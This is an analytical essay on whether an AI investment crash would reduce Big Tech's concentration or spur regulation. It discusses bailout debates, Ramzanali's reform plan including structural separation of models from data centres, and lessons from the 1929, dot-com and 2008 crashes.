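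If Marcus is right that AI models are easy to copy, Big Tech's loss could be more lasting. Search and social media made a few companies extremely powerful because each kept most of the customers in its market. With easily copied models, the hundreds of billions that Big Tech has spent will not buy it another near-monopoly. Brinkman (2026), in *Will AI Become an Airline?*, similarly asks whether providers will keep most of the value, as in search, or whether it will go to customers. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, adds that the American giants would like to stop competing with each other and be protected from Chinese rivals, which suggests that the competition is real.

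But a company can fail to win a new monopoly and still keep its old one. Google would still have its search business after a crash, and if OpenAI went out of business, Google would have one fewer competitor in answering people's questions.

### The bailout dispute

Government help could change who bears the losses. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that the federal government might provide a "backstop" for the company's data-centre financing, meaning a promise to pay lenders if OpenAI could not. Such a promise can lower a company's interest costs even if the government never pays out, because lenders charge less when they face less risk. Friar withdrew the remark after a public outcry, though Myers West told Hendrix that OpenAI had already published letters asking for federal loan guarantees. Later that month David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser,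 wrote that a reversal in AI investment "would risk recession".

Scherer warns that a bailout may not look like one. He borrows the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and loan guarantees, and covert ones, such as tax relief or exemptions from the law. Her covert bailouts include letting a dominant company buy a failing competitor when antitrust law would normally forbid it. In 2008 JPMorgan Chase took over the investment bank Bear Stearns after the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to absorb $30 billion of its losses. Bank of America and Wells Fargo also bought large rivals during the crisis. Wells Fargo, now the smallest of the four biggest American banks, has nearly three times the assets of the fifth-largest.

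The AI Now Institute says that an AI bailout has already begun. Its *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists tax credits for data centres, government stakes in AI companies, help with foreign sales and a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will power Microsoft's data centres. In its summary of a related op-ed, the institute says such support will protect companies if private investors pull back. That may be true, but most of the items are subsidies to a growing industry. The institute defines a bailout as support that prevents a collapse, and so far nobody has had to prevent a collapse.

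In his report, Scherer tries to answer the arguments for a rescue before companies make them:

| Argument for a rescue | Scherer's reply |
|---|---|
| China would take the lead | Generative AI is too unreliable for war, and targeted research funding can support any useful military applications |
| AI is too big to fail | It added little or nothing to GDP in 2025 and took resources from other industries |
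| The crash would spread | Technology companies are not banks, and bankruptcy courts can deal with them |
| Jobs would disappear | Nvidia and Alphabet together employ fewer people than General Motors did in 2008 |
| The economy needs the cloud | Governments should treat the cloud as a public utility and stop the giants from buying more of it |
| The companies are only short of cash | They can keep operating in bankruptcy while they restructure their debts |

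His low opinion of the technology is the weakest part of the case. He writes that generative AI tends to break down on even moderately complex tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the models' recent results or the growth in Anthropic's revenue. But his main argument holds even if AI is very useful. Under Chapter 11 of American bankruptcy law, a company can keep running its models and data centres and serving its customers while a court reduces its debts, though its shareholders may lose everything.

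The best case for a rescue is that it could prevent failures among private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system using money from insurers, pension funds and wealthy investors. Scherer cites a projection that these funds will put about $800 billion into AI data centres over three years. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), he concedes that failures among them could easily spread through the financial system. Officials let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail in September 2008, and almost immediately had to rescue the insurer AIG at a cost of more than $270 billion in today's money. Officials facing that prospect again could reasonably think an early guarantee for a few data-centre companies would cost less.

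Scherer would let borrowers fail and protect the financial system directly. He favours "speed bankruptcy" for failing financial companies, in which shareholders lose their stake overnight and bondholders become the owners, so the business can open as usual the next day. Unlike a guarantee, this would make investors bear the losses from their own mistakes. But officials would need the legal power to do it before a panic began.

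Neither side says much about how a rescue could also affect competition. Guaranteeing OpenAI's debts would keep a competitor to Google in business. It would also help OpenAI keep paying Microsoft and Oracle for computing power, so public money would support some of the companies that the critics want to weaken.

### When a crash would reduce concentration

A crash would leave the industry less concentrated only if the hyperscalers suffered losses they could not pass on. That could happen if they had borrowed heavily and demand for AI then fell sharply, leaving them with debts and contracts for data centres nobody wanted. A milder crash that ruined only developers and neoclouds would probably help the hyperscalers.

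The outcome would also depend on who bought the failed companies. If Anthropic's market value of about $1.3 trillion fell by 90%, the company would still cost around $130 billion, which few buyers outside Big Tech could pay. Scherer wants regulators to forbid sales to Big Tech. A bankruptcy court could then give a failed developer to its creditors, which would keep it independent unless its main creditors were the cloud companies it owed for computing power.

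New competitors would need computing power on fair terms too. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners*, argue that control of infrastructure will decide whether oligopolists or entrepreneurs build the next generation of AI applications. Open-weight models would help, since a start-up could use one without paying its developer, but the start-up would still need chips to run it. Scherer proposes structural separation, a rule that would stop one company from owning both cloud infrastructure and AI models. Myers West wants strong antitrust enforcement against the cloud companies for a similar reason.

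After an AI crash, Amazon, Google and Microsoft could offer to buy failing companies, and regulators might have only days to decide whether to allow the takeovers. In 2008, regulators helped to arrange several takeovers because large banks were ready to buy and the alternative was a disorderly collapse.

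## Would a crash make new rules more likely?

After Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, Congress passed a bank rescue in less than three weeks. It took another 21 months to pass a reform law, and by then several large banks had grown larger through takeovers made in autumn 2008. Reformers who expect an AI crash therefore want their laws ready before it happens.

### What reformers want ready

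Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, has published the most detailed plan. In *After the AI Crash* (2026), he argues that Congress scrambles for ideas in a crisis and shelves any reform that takes time to design. Hendrix (2026), in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, introduces him as someone who sees a crash as "a significant policy opportunity". His plan has eight parts:

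| Proposal | Main measures | Chief target |
|---|---|---|
| Financial engineering | Ban circular equity financing if it helped cause the crash; make companies disclose how they finance data centres; end state and local subsidies | Finance |
| Fraud | Seek prison sentences under existing criminal law | Finance |
| Public cloud | Buy failed data centres cheaply and run them as a public service | Corporate power |
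| Public research | Pay for scientific uses of AI that companies stop funding | Lost research |
| Workers | Raise and extend unemployment benefits; hire jobless digital workers; limit workplace monitoring | Hardship |
| Structural separation | Forbid companies that make AI models to own data centres, cloud services or chip businesses | Corporate power |
| Utility-style rules and a new regulator | Make cloud, chip and model companies treat customers equally | Corporate power |
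| Surveillance | Ban advertising, prices and wages that companies tailor to individuals using personal data | Corporate power |

Most of these proposals would make as much sense without a crash. Ramzanali accepts that Congress could pass them now, and thinks doing so might prevent or soften a crash. But he expects a crisis to create the political will to act.

Ramzanali's proposed ban on circular financing would stop suppliers from buying shares in their own customers. Nvidia would instead pay its spare profits to its shareholders, many of whom might put the money back into AI. But they would spread it across many companies, so one failure would do less damage. During the dot-com boom, the equipment makers Lucent, Nortel and Cisco provided customers with more than $10 billion in financing to buy their products, but he thinks that suppliers buying shares in unprofitable customers on today's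 scale is new.

For the public cloud, he suggests that national laboratories and similar centres bid when bankruptcy courts auction data centres. He warns them not to push up the price. Because AI chips age quickly, the government would also have to keep buying new ones, probably from Nvidia.

The AI Now Institute's proposals depend less on a crash. *Artificial Power* urges campaigners to organise around harms people already feel, support workers' organising, and press for rules that do not rely on companies' assurances. Myers West has also called for antitrust enforcement against the cloud companies.

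In June 2026, Myers West took a narrower list of requests to the Senate Banking Committee. In her testimony, *AI and the American Dream*, she asked Congress to act before a crisis by overseeing the industry's more opaque borrowing, investigating federal support for AI companies, and stopping the bailout that she believes has begun. She blamed concentrated control of the industry for many of its harms but made no antitrust demand, possibly because antitrust law belongs mainly to the Judiciary Committee. She also said that much of the damage would come "whether or not the 'AI bubble' bursts", through higher prices and lost jobs.

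One of her examples was a $7 billion infrastructure fund run by the investment firm Blue Owl. New York's and Pennsylvania's state pension plans have money in the fund, which has helped finance Meta's data centre in Louisiana. Public employees therefore have a reason to want the details published. After a crash, lenders could use the same connection to argue that a rescue would protect pensioners.

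In October 2026 the Open Markets Institute and Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition that campaigns for stricter financial rules, published another plan. *Brace for Impact* identifies weaknesses that could turn an AI crash into a general financial crisis and proposes ways to limit the damage. Wilkins (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds Signs the AI Bubble Is About to Blow* that the plan warns that financiers are repackaging speculative data-centre debt and selling it to pension funds and university endowments, much as banks did with subprime mortgages. The plan calls on regulators, Congress and the states to expose the industry's finances.

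These reformers work closely together. Ramzanali thanks Kak and Myers West for comments on his paper, and Myers West cites him and Scherer in her testimony. Disclosure is the demand they most clearly share, and also the easiest for large companies to tolerate.

### Separating models from data centres

Structural separation requires much more of those companies. Ramzanali calls his version "a Glass-Steagall for AI", after the 1933 law that separated two kinds of bank.

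If OpenAI ran out of money, Microsoft would lose its main AI customer, and its 26% stake in OpenAI would lose value. Oracle would be left with data centres it had built for its $300 billion contract with OpenAI. Nvidia would sell fewer chips to all three companies, and its investments in AI companies would lose value. Congress could then investigate, and might conclude that the losses spread so fast because suppliers owned stakes in their customers.

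The law would forbid a company that develops AI models, or software that uses them, to own data centres, cloud services, chip businesses or power plants. It could still rent computing power like any other customer. Microsoft would have to spin off Azure, its cloud business, and Alphabet would have to give up Google Cloud and its chip division. Amazon would have to split into a retailer and a cloud company, and the cloud company could not keep its stake in Anthropic. A depressed stock market would hinder these spin-offs less than it might seem, because existing shareholders would receive shares in the new companies. Nvidia, however, would have to find buyers for dozens of stakes in AI companies.

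Google could no longer use its search profits to build data centres for its own models, or give those models cheaper computing power than it offers rivals. An independent cloud company would also have less reason to copy a successful customer's product, one of Kshirsagar's worries.

The law would leave a good deal of power in place. Amazon, Microsoft and Google take 63% of cloud revenue, and after the split three independent cloud companies would take the same 63%. Google would also keep its search business. Ramzanali therefore also proposes rules like those governments apply to electricity and telephone companies, such as a duty to serve customers without discrimination.

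The rule is also very broad as he words it. A bank that writes software containing an AI model and runs it in its own data centre would break the law. Congress would need exemptions or a size threshold, and the companies affected would lobby hard over both. The rule could also raise costs, since a company that designs its chips and models together may run them more cheaply than separate companies could.

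### What earlier crashes produced

The original Glass-Steagall Act is the best precedent for the critics' hope. It separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which issue and trade securities. J.P. Morgan & Co. had to split in two, which produced Morgan Stanley. Congress passed the act after its own investigations found that combining the two businesses made the financial system more dangerous.

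But the law came almost four years after the 1929 crash, under a new president, when about a quarter of American workers were unemployed. Senator Carter Glass had introduced earlier versions of the bill, which supports Ramzanali's advice to prepare. Congress repealed the central parts in 1999.

Nearly nine million Americans lost their jobs in the 2008 crisis, and ten million lost their homes. Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which tightened supervision of large banks and created a new regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Ramzanali cites research that found the financial system safer afterwards. He also points out that the largest banks are now bigger than before the crisis, and that the government still stepped in when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, even though the bank was not on the official list of institutions whose failure would threaten the system.

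Stronger limits on banks had support after 2008 but failed. The Senate voted 61 to 33 against a cap on the size of the largest banks. Members of both parties introduced bills to bring back Glass-Steagall, and the Republican Party put the idea in its 2016 platform, but none of the bills got past introduction. Dodd-Frank did include the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks' trading for their own profit, but this was much milder than breaking up the banks.

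The dot-com crash is closer to the present case because it hit the technology industry. After it, financial rules tightened while limits on corporate power loosened. The main financial law was the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which the Senate passed 99 to 0. It required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, created a regulator for auditors, and barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

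Falling share prices alone did not produce that vote. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index had peaked in March 2000, but Congress passed the law only after the energy company Enron collapsed amid accounting fraud and the telecoms company WorldCom admitted in June 2002 to misstating its profits by billions of dollars. President George W. Bush, who generally favoured lighter regulation, signed it five weeks after WorldCom's admission.

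Two attempts to limit technology companies failed over the same period. In May 2000 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, asked Congress for a law on online privacy. In October 2001 its new chairman, Timothy Muris, dropped the request and promised to enforce existing laws more vigorously. In June 2000 a federal judge ordered the break-up of Microsoft. An appeals court threw out the order a year later, and in September 2001 the Justice Department said it would no longer seek a break-up.

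The crash was probably not the main cause of either reversal. Bush had appointed new officials, and the appeals court objected to the judge's conduct and to his failure to hold a proper hearing on the remedy. But neither the privacy law nor the break-up went ahead, despite an 80% fall in the Nasdaq.

The failure of the privacy law mattered more as time went on. Ramzanali, drawing on Matthew Crain's history of online advertising, writes that the dot-com bubble sped up the growth of advertising based on personal data. He expects AI companies to turn to the same business after a crash, when they need profits quickly. OpenAI has already moved to put advertisements in ChatGPT. A crash could therefore make the practices reformers want to ban more common before Congress acts.

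These cases suggest that crashes produce financial rules more readily than limits on corporate power. Legislators can trace investors' losses to false accounts or bad loans more easily than they can show that a company's size caused the crash. Large companies can also absorb the cost of extra reporting, but a break-up would take away part of their business, so they have far more reason to fight it.

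AI may be a partial exception, because some of the industry's financing also contributes to its concentration. A ban on circular equity financing would be a financial rule, but it would also stop Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia from buying influence over the developers they supply. The ban would have had more effect when Ramzanali proposed it in March 2026, because Anthropic can now raise money from the stock market instead.

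It is also unclear whether a crash would expose fraud. Ramzanali writes that there is no evidence of criminal fraud in the AI boom, despite the dispute over how companies account for ageing chips. Meta's auditor flagged the arrangement behind the Louisiana data centre as needing special attention, then approved it. If the losses in an AI crash came from legal deals that investors had misjudged, Congress would lack the kind of scandal that drove Sarbanes-Oxley.

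### Who would respond

Cummings forecasts that the Trump administration would put share prices first, which fits its record. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* describes investors and founders at an industry event in San Francisco celebrating the White House's hands-off approach. One in five members of Congress has household investments in AI companies or their suppliers, according to an analysis by the news site Sludge reported in Common Dreams' *Amid Urgent Demand for Oversight, Analysis Details 105 US Lawmakers Personally Invested* (2026). Those members would share their voters' interest in a quick recovery, though the finding does not prove that the investments change votes.

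A recession would strengthen the argument that regulation costs too much. Myers West estimated that if an AI sell-off erased $1 trillion of market value, consumers would spend about $35 billion less. For a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust, she and Ramzanali both use a figure of more than $20 trillion in lost household wealth. At the same rate, that would cut spending by about $700 billion, or more than 2% of the country's annual output. The estimate is rough, since people may react differently to a very large loss. But legislators facing a drop close to that size would hear from affected companies that new rules would delay hiring and investment.

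That objection is easier to answer for financial rules than for a break-up. Supporters of Sarbanes-Oxley could argue that honest accounts would bring investors back. A law breaking up Microsoft and Amazon would cause disruption at once, while any benefits would come years later.

The administration in office when a crash begins may be gone by the time reforms become law. Glass-Steagall took about 44 months from the start of its crash, Sarbanes-Oxley 28 and Dodd-Frank 22, and each time a different president had taken office by then. If an AI crash began in January 2027, the same intervals would put a new law between November 2028 and September 2030. The next president takes office in January 2029. Cummings's forecast therefore applies most directly to the first months of a crash, when officials decide whether to rescue companies and who may buy them. Those decisions could determine who owns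 the industry before Congress votes on its structure.

### Pressure without a crash

Demands for regulation have grown while the boom continues. In September 2026, 26 state attorneys general called on Congress to rein in AI (Tyson, 2026). The day before Tyson's article appeared, a bill was introduced in the Senate to pause AI research until the government had created a department to regulate it. But Common Dreams reported that month that Congress had adjourned until after the midterm elections without passing any law to regulate AI.

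Financial disclosure has attracted more support across party lines. IANS's *US senators seek greater disclosure of AI financing risks* (2026) describes the AUDIT AI Act, which two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced in November. The bill would require public companies outside the financial sector to report the separate entities, leases and guarantees behind their AI infrastructure. Ramzanali writes that technology companies have kept at least $120 billion of data-centre debt off their own books through such entities. Americans for Financial Reform had already backed another bill aimed at hidden financing in June, in *AFR Endorses the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026). The AUDIT AI Act was introduced during the sell-off in AI shares, so market fears may have helped it. Still, disclosure is the reform that crashes have most often produced, and it has found sponsors in both parties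 without a crash.

Local voters have gone further than Congress by rejecting data centres in nearly all of November's ballot measures. Some state politicians have also turned against the tax breaks that about forty states offer data centres. Missouri exempts a data centre from all state and local sales taxes if it invests $25 million and creates just ten jobs. In early 2026, politicians in Georgia, Virginia, Ohio and Illinois were pushing to reduce their states' exemptions.

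Residents can see where a data centre is being built, and they can vote on it without Congress or the president. But a vote against a new data centre does not reduce the market power of the companies that already own hundreds. If enough towns refuse new ones, computing power becomes scarcer. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which own much of it, could then charge more, while a new competitor would struggle to find anywhere to build.
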